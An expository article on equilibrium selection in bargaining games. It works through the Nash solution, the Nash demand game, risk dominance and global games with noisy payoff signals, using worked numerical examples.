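# Global games and noisy demands: using small uncertainty to predict a single bargaining outcome

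## Bargaining games with many equilibria

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who can gain by agreeing but want to divide the gain differently, such as a buyer and a seller, a firm and a union, or two states negotiating a treaty. Many of its models have a great many equilibria (outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone), ranging from nearly everything for one side to nearly everything for the other. An economist therefore can't use such a model to forecast a wage settlement.

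An equilibrium selection argument picks one equilibrium out of several. Two well-known arguments do this by adding a little uncertainty to the game. In a global game, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, players observe the payoffs with small private errors. In the other approach, which goes back to John Nash in 1953, players are unsure whether a given pair of demands will end in agreement. In both cases, the hope is that noise too small to matter for anyone's payoff will rule out all but one bargain.

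### The bargaining problem and the Nash solution

The formal study of bargaining starts with Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). A bargaining problem consists of the set of payoff pairs that two players can reach by agreeing, and the disagreement payoff each gets if they don't. Payoffs are utilities, numbers whose average each player tries to maximize. Nash assumed that the set is bounded, contains its boundary, and is convex, which means that the players can agree on a lottery between two bargains. He also assumed that the players are equally skilled and that each fully knows the other's preferences.

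For most purposes, it is enough to consider two players dividing a pie of 100. Each player's payoff is his share, and both get zero if they disagree.

Nash did not model the haggling. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and showed that only one bargain meets them. No other feasible bargain should be better for both players. If the situation is symmetric, the bargain should be too. Removing options that the players would not have chosen anyway should change nothing, and neither should a change in the units in which one player's utility is measured. The bargain that survives is the Nash solution, the feasible split that maximises the product of the two players' gains over disagreement:

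$$(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2).$$

With the pie of 100 this is x(100 − x), which is largest at 50:50, where it equals 2500.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the product-maximising point becomes (1, 1). No feasible point then has coordinates that sum to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the line segment from (1, 1) to that point feasible, and some points on it would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set that lies on or below the line where the coordinates sum to 2. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1) as the solution. Returning to the original set removes only points other than (1, 1), so the solution stays the same.

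Dropping the symmetry condition opens up a family of alternatives. The generalised Nash solution maximises

$$(x_1-d_1)^{w}(x_2-d_2)^{1-w},$$

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a weight above one half favours player 1. With the pie of 100, player 1 gets exactly 100w. So 60:40 is the generalised solution for w = 0.6, and any division that gives both players something is the generalised solution for some weight. An analyst who can choose the weight after seeing the bargain can explain anything. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, argue that equal weights need a justification too, for instance from equity.

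### The demand game and its equilibria

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, approached the same problem through a game with explicit moves. In this game, now called the Nash demand game, two players name their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible (for the pie, if they total 100 or less), each player receives what he demanded. Otherwise, both receive the disagreement payoff.

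A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only his own. Suppose the players demand 60 and 40 from a pie of 100. If player 1 asks for less than 60, he gets less. If he asks for more, the total exceeds 100 and he gets zero. The same reasoning applies to player 2, and to any other pair of demands that adds up to 100, so every exact division of the pie is an equilibrium, including 99:1 and 50:50. Crawford (2013) gives this argument in a set of lectures, *Behavioural Economics*, and concludes that equilibrium is no help in choosing among the efficient agreements. He treats bargaining as essentially a coordination problem, in which each side's demand depends on what it expects the other to expect.

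There is also an equilibrium with no agreement, in which both players demand the whole pie of 100. Player 1 could make the demands compatible only by asking for nothing, which would give him zero, the same as disagreement. So he can't gain by changing his demand, and neither can player 2.

Game theorists have many refinements, which are tests meant to rule out equilibria that depend on implausible behaviour. The best known is Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection. It requires that each player's strategy remain a best reply when the other player makes every possible mistake with some tiny probability, for at least one way of letting those probabilities shrink to zero. This test does not rule out any exact division that gives both players something, because every such division is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player's demand is the only best reply to the other's.

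Small trembles do little to narrow the set of equilibria. Suppose the players name whole numbers, and player 2 means to demand 40 but one time in a hundred names a number from 0 to 100 at random. Player 1 then earns an average of about 59.6 by demanding 60, about 58.7 by demanding 59, and about 0.24 by demanding 61, so player 1 should still demand 60. The same reasoning holds for splits of 30:70 and 80:20, with trembles of this size or smaller. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of the field, states that in general strict equilibria pass every test of this kind that theorists had proposed.

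Perfection does not even rule out the pair (100, 100). By a theorem in van Damme's survey, an equilibrium of a finite two-player game is perfect whenever neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A demand of 100 is not weakly dominated, because it is the best reply to an opponent who asks for nothing. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium is a stricter test, which requires mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more to be much rarer than those that reduce it less. Asking for nothing then becomes the rarest mistake, so a demand of 99 does better than a demand of 100, and the equilibrium without agreement is ruled out. All the exact divisions that give both players something remain.

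In a passage that van Damme quotes, Nash proposed to escape "this troublesome nonuniqueness" by comparing the "relative stabilities" of the equilibria.

### A game with two demands each

The smallest bargaining game with multiple equilibria gives each player two possible demands. The players divide a pie of 100. Player 1 can demand 60 or 30, and player 2 can demand 70 or 40. If they disagree, both get zero. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

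| | Player 2 demands 40 | Player 2 demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 30** | 30, 40 | 30, 70 |

The demands 60 and 40 form an equilibrium because player 1 would get only 30 by asking for less, and player 2 would get 0 by asking for more. The demands 30 and 70 form another, because player 1 would get 0 by asking for 60, and player 2 would get only 40 by asking for less. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, so they cannot settle on one by picking the one they both prefer.

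In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Player 1 is indifferent between demanding 60 and 30 when player 2 asks for 40 half the time, since half of 60 is the 30 he can get for certain. Player 2 is indifferent between demanding 40 and 70 when player 1 asks for 60 with probability 3/7, since 4/7 of 70 is 40. With these probabilities, talks break down with probability 3/14, about one time in five, and the average payoffs are only 30 and 40. Connell and Rasmusen study equilibria of this type in *Splitting a Pie* and explain why the demands must form pairs that add up to exactly 100, as 60 does with 40 and 30 with 70. When players can demand any amount, the game has a continuum of these equilibria.

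In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between the two pure equilibria. For each equilibrium, the method multiplies what one player would lose by deviating alone by what the other would lose by doing the same. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

At 60:40, player 1 would lose 30 by switching alone to their demand in the 30:70 split, and player 2 would lose 40 by doing the same, so the product of their losses is 1200. At 30:70, each would lose 30 by switching alone to their demand in the 60:40 split, so the product is 900. The 60:40 split is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

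The Nash products of the two splits, 60 × 40 = 2400 and 30 × 70 = 2100, rank them in the same order, and this is no accident. Write H₁ and L₁ for player 1's high and low demands and H₂ and L₂ for player 2's. Assume that each high demand exactly exhausts the pie when it meets the other player's low demand. The two high demands together must then exceed the pie, the two low demands must fit inside it, and the table always has the pattern above. The products of the deviation losses are

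$$(H_1-L_1)\,L_2 = H_1L_2 - L_1L_2 \quad\text{at the split } (H_1, L_2),$$

$$L_1\,(H_2-L_2) = L_1H_2 - L_1L_2 \quad\text{at the split } (L_1, H_2).$$

The term L₁L₂ appears in both expressions and cancels when we compare them, leaving the two Nash products, H₁L₂ and L₁H₂. In the example, the common term is 30 × 40 = 1200. Subtracting it reduces the Nash products from 2400 to 1200 and from 2100 to 900.

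Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, proves this for general utility functions and any disagreement payoff, then extends it to the full demand game by showing that the other demands do not matter. A player who is unsure which of two exact divisions his opponent has in mind will never ask for anything in between, because such a demand carries the same risk of breakdown as the higher one and yields less. Each pairwise comparison therefore needs only a two-by-two table. If the Nash solution is unique, it risk-dominates every other division. With the pie of 100, that solution is the 50:50 split.

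The ranking depends on features of the problem that are easy to get wrong. Suppose player 2 has an outside offer, so that disagreement pays her 20 instead of zero. The Nash products become 60 × 20 = 1200 for 60:40 and 30 × 50 = 1500 for 30:70, so the risk-dominant split changes to 30:70. It also changes without the outside offer if player 1 is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of his share, because the products are then about 310 and 383. The rule for leftovers matters less here. When the players ask for 30 and 40, the remaining 30 is wasted, which Connell and Rasmusen call a strange outcome for successful bargaining. They prefer to divide the whole pie in proportion to the demands. The deviation products for 60:40 and 30:70 would then be roughly 686 and 386, or 600 and 450 if the leftover were split equally, so 60:40 remains risk-dominant under either rule.

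Harsanyi and Selten, as Kamijo explains, use the players' beliefs to justify why they should care about a product of losses. Player 1 does not know what probability player 2 assigns to his asking for 60, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Player 2 will settle for 40 if she puts that probability above 3/7. Player 1 therefore expects her to settle for 40 with probability 4/7, which makes asking for 60 worth about 34.3 to him, more than the safe 30. Player 2 reasons in the same way and expects player 1 to ask for 60 with probability one half. Asking for 70 is then worth 35 to her, less than the safe 40, so both players choose the 60:40 split.

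The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the even spread of beliefs, which Harsanyi and Selten simply assume. A player who had watched twenty similar bargains end at 30:70 would have no reason to start with such beliefs. The global-game argument is an attempt to derive beliefs of this kind from the players' actual information, which would be more convincing.

### Where noise can enter

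So far both players have known the whole table and known that the other knows it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A private signal is information that only one player sees, typically the true value of something plus a random error.

Even very accurate private signals destroy common knowledge. Suppose each player measures the size of the pie with an error of at most 1, and player 1 reads 100. He knows that the pie is between 99 and 101, so player 2's reading must be between 98 and 102. If she read 98, she would think his reading might be as low as 96, and if he had read 96, he would think hers might be as low as 94. Each further step of "he thinks that she thinks" widens the range by 2 at either end, so no useful bound on the pie is common knowledge, even though both players may know its size almost exactly.

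Global games put the noise in what the players know about the payoffs. Each player sees a slightly inaccurate version of the payoff table and uses it to choose a demand, one player between 60 and 30 and the other between 70 and 40. The noise can instead be in the demands, as in a model that Carlsson published in 1991. Player 1 might mean to ask for 60, for example, but actually ask for 60.4 or 59.7. A third option, Nash's smoothing, puts the noise in the test of compatibility, so that demands adding up to 101 still have some chance of success and the probability of agreement falls smoothly as the total rises.

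## Solving a two-demand game with noisy payoff signals

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) define a global game as one in which a random draw picks the payoff table from a family of tables and each player observes the result with a small error. They prove that with two players and two actions each, iterated deletion of dominated strategies forces both players into the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error vanishes. In the example with the splits 60:40 and 30:70, the predicted split is 60:40.

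### The model and the theorem

Write t for the state, the random number that determines which table the players face. Player 1 sees a signal x₁ and player 2 sees a signal x₂, where

$$x_1=t+\kappa e_1,\qquad x_2=t+\kappa e_2.$$

The errors e₁ and e₂ are random, and κ sets their size. The players know how the payoffs depend on t, the prior probability of each value of t, and how the errors are distributed. Neither sees t or the other's signal. A strategy therefore specifies a demand for every signal a player might receive. Even if player 1 receives the signal 0, player 2 doesn't know that, so she has to consider what he would demand at other signals, such as 1 or −2.

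In each round of iterated deletion, the players discard every one of these strategies that is not a best reply to anything the other might still do. The theorem describes the strategies that remain at the end.

Yildiz's 2010 lecture slides, *Global Games*, list its technical conditions. The payoffs must change smoothly with the state, at a bounded rate. The prior must have a smooth, bounded density that is positive everywhere. The errors must be bounded and independent of the state, with a continuous density. They don't have to be symmetric, and the two players' errors may be correlated.

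The condition with more economic content is about which tables the family contains. An action's dominance region is the set of states in which that action is best whatever the other player does. Suppose the state can vary continuously from its actual value to one in the dominance region of a 60:40 demand, and that 60:40 is either risk-dominant or the only equilibrium at every state along the way. Then, if the errors are small enough, a player who observes the actual state has only one demand left after deletion, their share of the 60:40 split.

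When the state is a single number and higher values always favour the same equilibrium, the path is an interval. Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, points out that dominance regions at both ends of the line are then enough. From any state with two equilibria, one can reach a dominance region by moving either up or down, without the risk-dominant equilibrium changing on the way.

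In a companion paper, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) call selection rules that rest on assumed beliefs, such as Harsanyi and Selten's, somewhat ad hoc. In their own model, players' expectations follow from how the players learn the payoffs.

### Adding a state to the 60:40 game

To apply the theorem, an analyst has to choose a family of tables that contains the actual one. A simple choice is to let t add to player 1's payoff from demanding 60 and subtract from player 2's payoff from demanding 70, whether or not the demands are compatible:

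| | Player 2 demands 40 | Player 2 demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 60** | 60 + t, 40 | t, −t |
| **Player 1 demands 30** | 30, 40 | 30, 70 − t |

When t = 0, this is the original game. One could think of t as outsiders' reaction to toughness. When t is positive, player 1's supporters reward him for being tough and player 2's supporters punish her for it.

If t is above 30, player 1 earns more than 30 by asking for 60 even if the talks fail, so he asks for 60 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 would get less than 40 from asking for 70 even if she succeeded, so she asks for 40. Both demands are dominant, so the split is 60:40.

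If t is below −30, the only equilibrium is 30:70. Player 1 asks for 30 because even a successful demand of 60 would give him less than that, and player 2's best reply is to demand 70. Demanding 70 becomes dominant for her only when t is below −40, where it would earn her more than 40 even without an agreement.

Between −30 and 30, both splits are equilibria. The actual game, at t = 0, lies in the middle of this range.

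Suppose that t is equally likely to take any value from −100 to 100, and that each player's error is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, independently of the other's. A player's best estimate of t is his own signal, except near the ends of the range. The two players' signals differ by at most 2.

### Deletion, round by round

In the first round, only players with extreme signals can rule out a demand. Player 1 asks for 60 if his signal is above 30, because he then expects t to be above 30. Player 2 asks for 40 if her signal is above 30.

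Player 1 has no dominant demand when his signal is 29. If player 2 asks for 70, asking for 60 gives him 29 on average, slightly less than the safe 30. But asking for 60 gives him much more if she asks for 40, so he should do it as long as he thinks the probability that she asks for 40 is at least 1/60. After the first round, he knows that she asks for 40 whenever her signal is above 30. Given his signal of 29, there is a 1/8 chance that her signal is above 30, so he asks for 60.

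The same calculation works for player 1's signals down to about 28.45, where the chance that player 2's signal exceeds 30 has dropped to 2.6 percent, exactly the chance player 1 needs. The corresponding signal for player 2 is about 28.42. After the second round, each player's behaviour is settled for signals down to about 28.4 instead of 30.

In the third round, player 1 knows that player 2 asks for 40 at any signal above 28.42, and player 2 knows that player 1 asks for 60 at any signal above 28.45. The thresholds drop again, to about 27.05 and 27.04. Every later round lowers them further, but by less each time, because at lower signals player 1 has to be more confident before he gives up his safe payoff, and player 2 has to be more confident before she gives up her high demand.

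A second chain of deletions starts from the low end of the signal range. In the first round, player 1 asks for 30 at signals below −30, and player 2 asks for 70 at signals below −40. In the second round, player 2's threshold rises from −40 to about −29.1, because she now knows what player 1 does below −30. From then on, the two thresholds rise together.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018) describe the mechanism as contagion, in which an action that is dominant in some states affects behaviour in more distant states where it isn't dominant. The spread is slow in the example, where the upper thresholds take more than seventy rounds to get from 30 to below 0. With errors a tenth as large, they take more than seven hundred, because each player can then infer the other's signal to within a much narrower range. Each round requires one more layer of reasoning about the other player's reasoning.

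Players are unlikely to work through seven hundred layers of deletion. They don't need to if they already expect each other to switch at the right signal, because each then only has to respond to the behaviour he expects. The deletion argument shows that no other pair of expectations is consistent with both players choosing rationally and expecting each other to do so.

### The switching signals

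The thresholds that come down from above must stop somewhere, at ξ₁ for player 1 and ξ₂ for player 2. Each player must be indifferent between his two demands at his own stopping point, since otherwise another round would move his threshold.

Let q be the probability that player 1, having observed exactly ξ₁, assigns to player 2's signal being above ξ₂. This is the probability that she asks for 40. Demanding 60 gives him 60q + ξ₁ on average, and demanding 30 gives him 30, so

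$$q=\frac{30-\xi_1}{60}.$$

Let r be the probability that player 2, having observed exactly ξ₂, assigns to player 1's signal being above ξ₁, in which case he asks for 60. Demanding 70 gives her 70(1 − r) − ξ₂ on average, and demanding 40 gives her 40, so

$$r=\frac{30-\xi_2}{70}.$$

These two equations have four unknowns. To solve them, we need a fact about q and r that *Global Games* (Oyama 2024), another set of lecture slides, uses to prove the theorem for games in which the players' payoffs differ. The gap between the signals, x₂ − x₁, equals κ(e₂ − e₁), because t cancels. With a flat prior, a player's own signal gives no information about this gap. A player who reads 5 and a player who reads −20 have the same beliefs about how far the other's reading is above or below their own.

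So q is the probability that the gap is larger than ξ₂ − ξ₁. And r, the probability that x₁ is above ξ₁ when x₂ equals ξ₂, is the probability that the gap is smaller than ξ₂ − ξ₁. One or the other must happen, and a tie has probability zero. Hence q + r = 1, or

$$\frac{30-\xi_1}{60}+\frac{30-\xi_2}{70}=1.$$

The two stopping points must also be close together. If they were further apart than the signals can be, one player would be certain of what the other does, while indifference requires him to be uncertain. As the errors shrink, ξ₁ and ξ₂ therefore approach a common value c, which satisfies

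$$(30-c)\left(\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{70}\right)=1,\qquad c=30-\frac{4200}{130}=-\frac{30}{13}\approx-2.31.$$

The thresholds that rise from below must satisfy the same equation. Both fractions fall as the signals rise, so the upper and lower thresholds can both satisfy it only if they coincide, which leaves no gap in which the demands are undetermined. Above the cut-off the players demand 60 and 40, and below it they demand 30 and 70.

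With a flat prior, this uniqueness doesn't depend on the errors being tiny. For errors of up to 1 in either direction, the exact switching signals are about −2.27 for player 1 and −2.35 for player 2. If t is 0, neither player's signal can be below −1, so they always agree on 60:40.

The risk-dominant equilibrium also changes at the cut-off. At state t, the product of the losses from deviating alone is (30 + t)(40 + t) at 60:40 and (30 − t)² at 30:70. At t = 0, these are 1200 and 900. The two products are equal when 1200 + 70t = 900 − 60t, which gives the same cut-off, t = −30/13.

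The match holds for every two-by-two game of this kind. Write a₁ and a₂ for the players' losses from leaving one equilibrium alone, and b₁ and b₂ for their losses from leaving the other. To be willing to play his part in the first equilibrium, a player has to believe that his opponent will play hers with probability at least b₁/(a₁ + b₁), and for the opponent the figure is b₂/(a₂ + b₂). Multiplying out shows that

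$$\frac{b_1}{a_1+b_1}+\frac{b_2}{a_2+b_2}<1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad b_1b_2<a_1a_2.$$

The first equilibrium is risk-dominant when the two required probabilities add up to less than one. In a global game, the product of losses comes from comparing this sum with the probabilities that players at the switching signals hold, which add up to one.

### Why the shape of the errors doesn't matter

The formula for the cut-off does not include the distribution of the errors. At −2.31, player 1 needs q = 7/13 and player 2 needs r = 6/13, and both numbers come from the payoffs alone. The errors only determine how far apart the switching signals must be for the players to hold those beliefs. In the example with errors of up to 1, this distance is about 0.08. It would be different if the distribution were lopsided, or if player 2 measured t ten times more accurately than player 1, but it would still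 shrink in proportion to κ.

The players are also much surer of each other than in Harsanyi and Selten's story, where player 1 gives player 2 only a 4/7 chance of settling for 40. In the global game, a player 1 whose signal is 0 is certain that player 2 will ask for 40, because her signal can't be below −2. Only players whose signals are very close to the cut-off are in real doubt, and their doubt is enough to determine where everyone switches.

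With more than two players, noisy signals and risk dominance can predict different outcomes. Suppose that several parties each choose between a safe payoff s and a joint deal, which pays those who join 1 if everyone joins and nothing otherwise. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, as worked out in Carlsson and van Damme's stag hunt paper, three parties choose the deal if (1 − s)² is greater than s, that is, for s below about 0.38. If the parties instead see noisy signals of s, with errors from the same distribution, a party whose signal is at the switching point between the deal and the safe payoff considers it equally likely that neither, one, or both of the others have more favourable signals. It therefore puts a probability of 1/3 on both joining, so the switching point is s = 1/3. With a safe payoff of 0.35, risk dominance predicts the deal, while the model with noisy signals predicts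 that it fails.

Allowing more than two actions also causes a problem. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome in a large class of such games, but that outcome may depend on the shape of the error distribution.

### Should remote states decide the actual bargain?

Suppose again that t is 0 and that the errors are at most 1. Both players know that t is between −2 and 2, so both rule out states above 30, where demanding 60 is worthwhile even if the talks fail. Yet the deletion from above could not start without those states. It seems strange that states both players have ruled out should determine the outcome of their game.

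The oddity is easier to see in a game where both players prefer the same equilibrium. In an example Yildiz uses, two partners each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each gets t. A partner who invests alone gets t − 1, and one who doesn't invest gets 0. Investing is dominant when t is above 1, and not investing is dominant when t is below 0. When the partners observe t with small errors, each invests only if the value they observe is above 0.5. So when t is 0.4, both know that investing together would earn each of them about 0.4, but neither invests. A partner who sees a negative t won't invest, so one who sees a t slightly above 0 fears investing alone and doesn't invest either, and the same reasoning repeats for higher values up to 0.5.

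The usual reply is that the argument starts from remote states, but they do not determine which equilibrium is selected. More precisely, Oyama states that the equilibrium selected at a given state depends neither on the prior nor on the payoffs at other states, as long as the assumptions hold.

We can check this in the bargaining example by changing the remote games and leaving the actual one alone. Suppose that every point of t above 10 counts three times as much. Demanding 60 then becomes dominant for player 1 at about t = 16.7 instead of 30, but the cut-off stays at −2.31. For a more drastic change, suppose that t matters only if the players agree, so that a clash always gives both players zero. Demanding 60 is now never dominant, because it earns nothing against 70. But when t is above 30, player 2 still prefers 40 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 can infer this and demand 60, so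 the deletion can still start. The cut-off moves to about −4.29. The demands at t = 0 are still 60 and 40, because the products of losses in that table are still 1200 and 900.

This is a good answer to the complaint that an analyst could get any result by inventing suitable remote games. The analyst can move the cut-off, but can't move it past the actual game without breaking one of the conditions.

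The prior matters little for a similar reason. When the errors are tiny, a player only compares states very close to his signal, and any continuous density is nearly flat over such a small range, so the calculation with the flat prior is nearly right. Suppose t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The chance that t exceeds 30 is about one in a billion. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, there is still a unique outcome, and both players switch at about −2.5.

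However, whether the errors count as tiny depends on the prior. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the players switch at about −8.7. Since t is usually near 0, a player who reads −8 suspects that his reading is too low and expects the other's to be higher. The probabilities q and r now add up to more than one, which favours 60:40. With a standard deviation of 2, the game no longer has a single predicted outcome. In one equilibrium, the players ask for 60 and 40 at all signals above about −35. In another, they do so only at signals above about 30, so at t = 0 they normally end up at 30:70.

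The prediction therefore depends on how fast the errors shrink relative to the uncertainty in the prior. Carlsson and van Damme hold the prior fixed while the errors vanish. The 2024 version of Yildiz's *Global Games* analyses the investment game when the prior becomes sharper at the same time. With normal distributions, the outcome depends essentially on the standard deviation of the errors divided by the variance of the prior. If this ratio goes to zero, the partners switch at one half, as risk dominance predicts. If the ratio stays at a suitable constant while both kinds of uncertainty shrink, the cut-off can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the mean of the prior. Any equilibrium can then be selected, even though the partners are almost certain of the payoffs. Public news about the payoffs can undo the risk-dominant selection because it sharpens both players' priors.

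The objection is right that slight uncertainty about the payoffs is not enough. The players' private readings must also be much more informative than what they knew in common beforehand, and whether they are depends on the facts of the particular negotiation. This is plausible if each side has done its own detailed valuation of an unfamiliar asset, but much less so in a wage round where both sides work from the same published accounts.

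### When dominance regions are missing

Suppose the players know that t is always between −20 and 20. Both splits are then equilibria of the game with known payoffs, whatever the state. In the noisy game, asking for 60 at every signal and asking for 40 at every signal are best replies to each other, as are asking for 30 at every signal and asking for 70 at every signal. Neither player has a dominant demand at any signal, so iterated deletion removes nothing. Noise therefore doesn't reduce the multiplicity, however small the errors are.

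But predicting the actual bargain, at t = 0, requires a dominance region on only one side. Let t range from −20 to 40, which restores the states above 30 but not those below −30. The deletion from above runs as before and stops at −2.31. Below that point, the players may switch to 30 and 70, or they may keep asking for 60 and 40 at every signal. At t = 0, however, they must ask for 60 and 40. This fits the theorem, which requires a path to a dominance region only for the equilibrium being selected.

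The dominance region on the other side would not help. If t ranges from −50 to 20, the deletion from below stops at −2.31, so both splits remain possible at t = 0. An analyst who wants to predict 60:40 therefore has to name a possible state in which that split is forced on the players. In the version where t matters only after an agreement, player 2 would value her share of 70 so little in that state that she would rather have 40 for certain.

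Such states can be hard to find when the payoffs result from earlier decisions. Chassang considers a principal who buys capital. Two agents then see how much she bought and choose whether to cooperate. She can use the selected outcome to decide how much to buy only if the theorem applies to every game that her choice could create. Chassang notes that the usual assumption about dominance regions may fail in such settings.

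Even when dominance regions exist, the agents' cut-off may not approach the risk-dominant one equally fast for all amounts of capital. The theorem guarantees only that it does so for each amount as the errors shrink. Chassang gives a hypothetical example in which, however small the errors, the cut-off is still far from its limit for some amount of capital. The principal might then pick exactly that amount, and her choice would never converge to the one she would make in the limit. He rules this out by proving that the convergence is uniform, provided that the possible games all have dominance regions and that there are common limits on how abruptly their payoffs change and how weakly they respond to the state. The same issue arises in bargaining whenever one side can invest in a better outside offer before the demands are made.

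## Which kinds of payoff uncertainty select an outcome

In the global game, both players receive noisy signals of the same state, so when player 1 learns about his own payoffs, he also learns something about player 2's. Negotiators, however, often know what a deal is worth to themselves and can only guess what it is worth to the other side. This kind of uncertainty can leave every equilibrium in place, depending on how large it is and how the two sides' private information is related.

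### Small, unrelated doubts

In the earlier game with the splits 60:40 and 30:70, suppose that player 1 gets a private bonus from asking for 60 and player 2 gets one from asking for 40, whether or not the talks succeed. A negative bonus represents a distaste for the demand. Each player knows only their own bonus. The two bonuses are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

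In one equilibrium, player 1 asks for 60 unless his bonus is below −30, and player 2 asks for 40 unless hers is below −40. The chance of a bonus below −30 is about one in a billion, so the players practically always agree on 60:40. In another, each player departs from 30:70 only if their bonus is above 30, which is just as unlikely. In a third, player 1 asks for 60 when his bonus is above about 0.9, and player 2 asks for 40 when hers is above about 0.2. Each player's bonus determines their demand, but the demand looks random to the other player, who can't see the bonus, and the odds are nearly the same as in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

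Economists first studied such shocks to explain mixed equilibria like the third one. In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, Harsanyi (1973) asked why players would randomise in exactly the proportions that an equilibrium requires. He proved that in almost every finite game, each equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the limit of equilibria of games with small independent payoff shocks, in which nearly every player has a single best action. This result, which game theorists call purification, is a good justification for mixed strategies, but it also justifies all the other equilibria, so it can't be used to choose between 60:40 and 30:70.

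Iterated deletion shows where the argument for a single outcome fails. A player 1 with a bonus of 29 would ask for 60 if he thought there was at least a 1/60 chance that player 2 would ask for 40. She is certain to ask for 40 only if her own bonus is above 30. He learns nothing about her bonus from his own, so he puts the chance of that at one in a billion. Deletion therefore rules out almost nothing after the first round.

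Independent shocks can do more to select an outcome when the players move in turn. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) uses them to restrict what a player infers after an unexpected move. Players who name their demands at the same time make no such inferences, because neither sees the other's demand before choosing.

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, set a harder test than Harsanyi's. They call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has some equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. This includes games with correlated information as well as those with independent shocks. The 30:70 split passes Harsanyi's test but fails this one, because an information structure like that of a global game can eliminate it.

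### Large shocks and correlated shocks

If the bonuses remain independent but have a standard deviation of 30, the player with a bonus of 29 believes there is a 16 percent chance that player 2's bonus is above 30. That is far more than the 1/60 he needs, so he asks for 60. The deletion continues until only one equilibrium is left.

But a single equilibrium can still produce different splits. In this equilibrium, player 1 asks for 60 about 66 percent of the time and player 2 asks for 40 about 70 percent of the time, independently of each other. They agree on 60:40 in 46 percent of cases and on 30:70 in 10 percent. In 24 percent, both make their lower demand and waste part of the pie, and in 19 percent the talks fail. An analyst can usefully forecast how often each outcome will occur, but not how a particular negotiation will end.

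Correlated bonuses give a sharper result with much less noise. If the standard deviation is again 5 and the two bonuses have a correlation of 0.99, a player 1 with a bonus of 29 expects player 2's to be about 28.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance that hers is above 30 is then 3.4 percent, which is enough for him to ask for 60. The deletion ends with both players switching at a bonus of about −3.6, so they agree on 60:40 when both bonuses are close to zero. They agree on 30:70 only when both bonuses are clearly negative, and they rarely miscoordinate.

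Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, puts all these cases into one model. Two players each choose action α or β. If both choose α, each gets x, and if both choose β, each gets y. If they choose differently, the one who chose α gets v and the other gets u. Both matching pairs are equilibria, because x is greater than u and y is greater than v. Each player also receives a normally distributed shock to the payoff from each action, with mean zero and standard deviation s, and sees only their own shocks. The two players' shocks to the same action have correlation φ. In the simplest version, shocks to different actions are uncorrelated.

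The proof of uniqueness comes down to a comparison of two slopes. Let z be a player's shock to α minus their shock to β, and suppose that the other player switches from β to α at some value r. Write K for x − u + y − v. A player whose own z is exactly r is indifferent between the actions if

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma r}{\sqrt2}\right)=\frac{r+x-u}{K},\qquad \gamma=\frac1s\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}},$$

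where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The left side is the probability this player gives to the other choosing β, and the right side is the probability that would make the player indifferent. The left side never rises faster than γ/(2√π), while the right side always rises at the rate 1/K. If the first rate is below the second, the two sides can be equal at only one value of r. Rearranging gives Ui's sufficient condition:

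$$s>\frac{K}{2\sqrt\pi}\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}}.$$

The shocks must therefore be large if they are unrelated, but can be tiny if they are nearly the same for both players. The table gives the smallest standard deviation that guarantees uniqueness in Ui's example, where x = 2, y = 1 and u = v = 0. The third column is for a variant in which the players don't know their own payoffs and see only noisy signals of a shared shock, as in a global game. The last column applies the same slope comparison to the bonuses in the 60:40 game.

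| Correlation | Ui's example, own payoffs known | Ui's example, payoffs seen with error | 60:40 game, own bonus known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | no value is enough | 25.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.8 |

The first row shows a difference between the two versions of Ui's example. A large shock always matters to players who know their own payoffs. If players instead see only uncorrelated signals, those signals contain no information about the shared payoffs, so the players ignore them and play the original game, which has both equilibria.

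Two entries in the same column can also correspond to very different behaviour. The switching point depends on s and φ only through γ, so players switch at about r = −1.8 both when s is 0.85 with no correlation and when s is 0.06 with a correlation of 0.99. In the first case, each player's z falls below −1.8 about 7 percent of the time, and both choose α in about 87 percent of plays. In the second, −1.8 is more than twenty standard deviations from the mean, so both practically always choose α.

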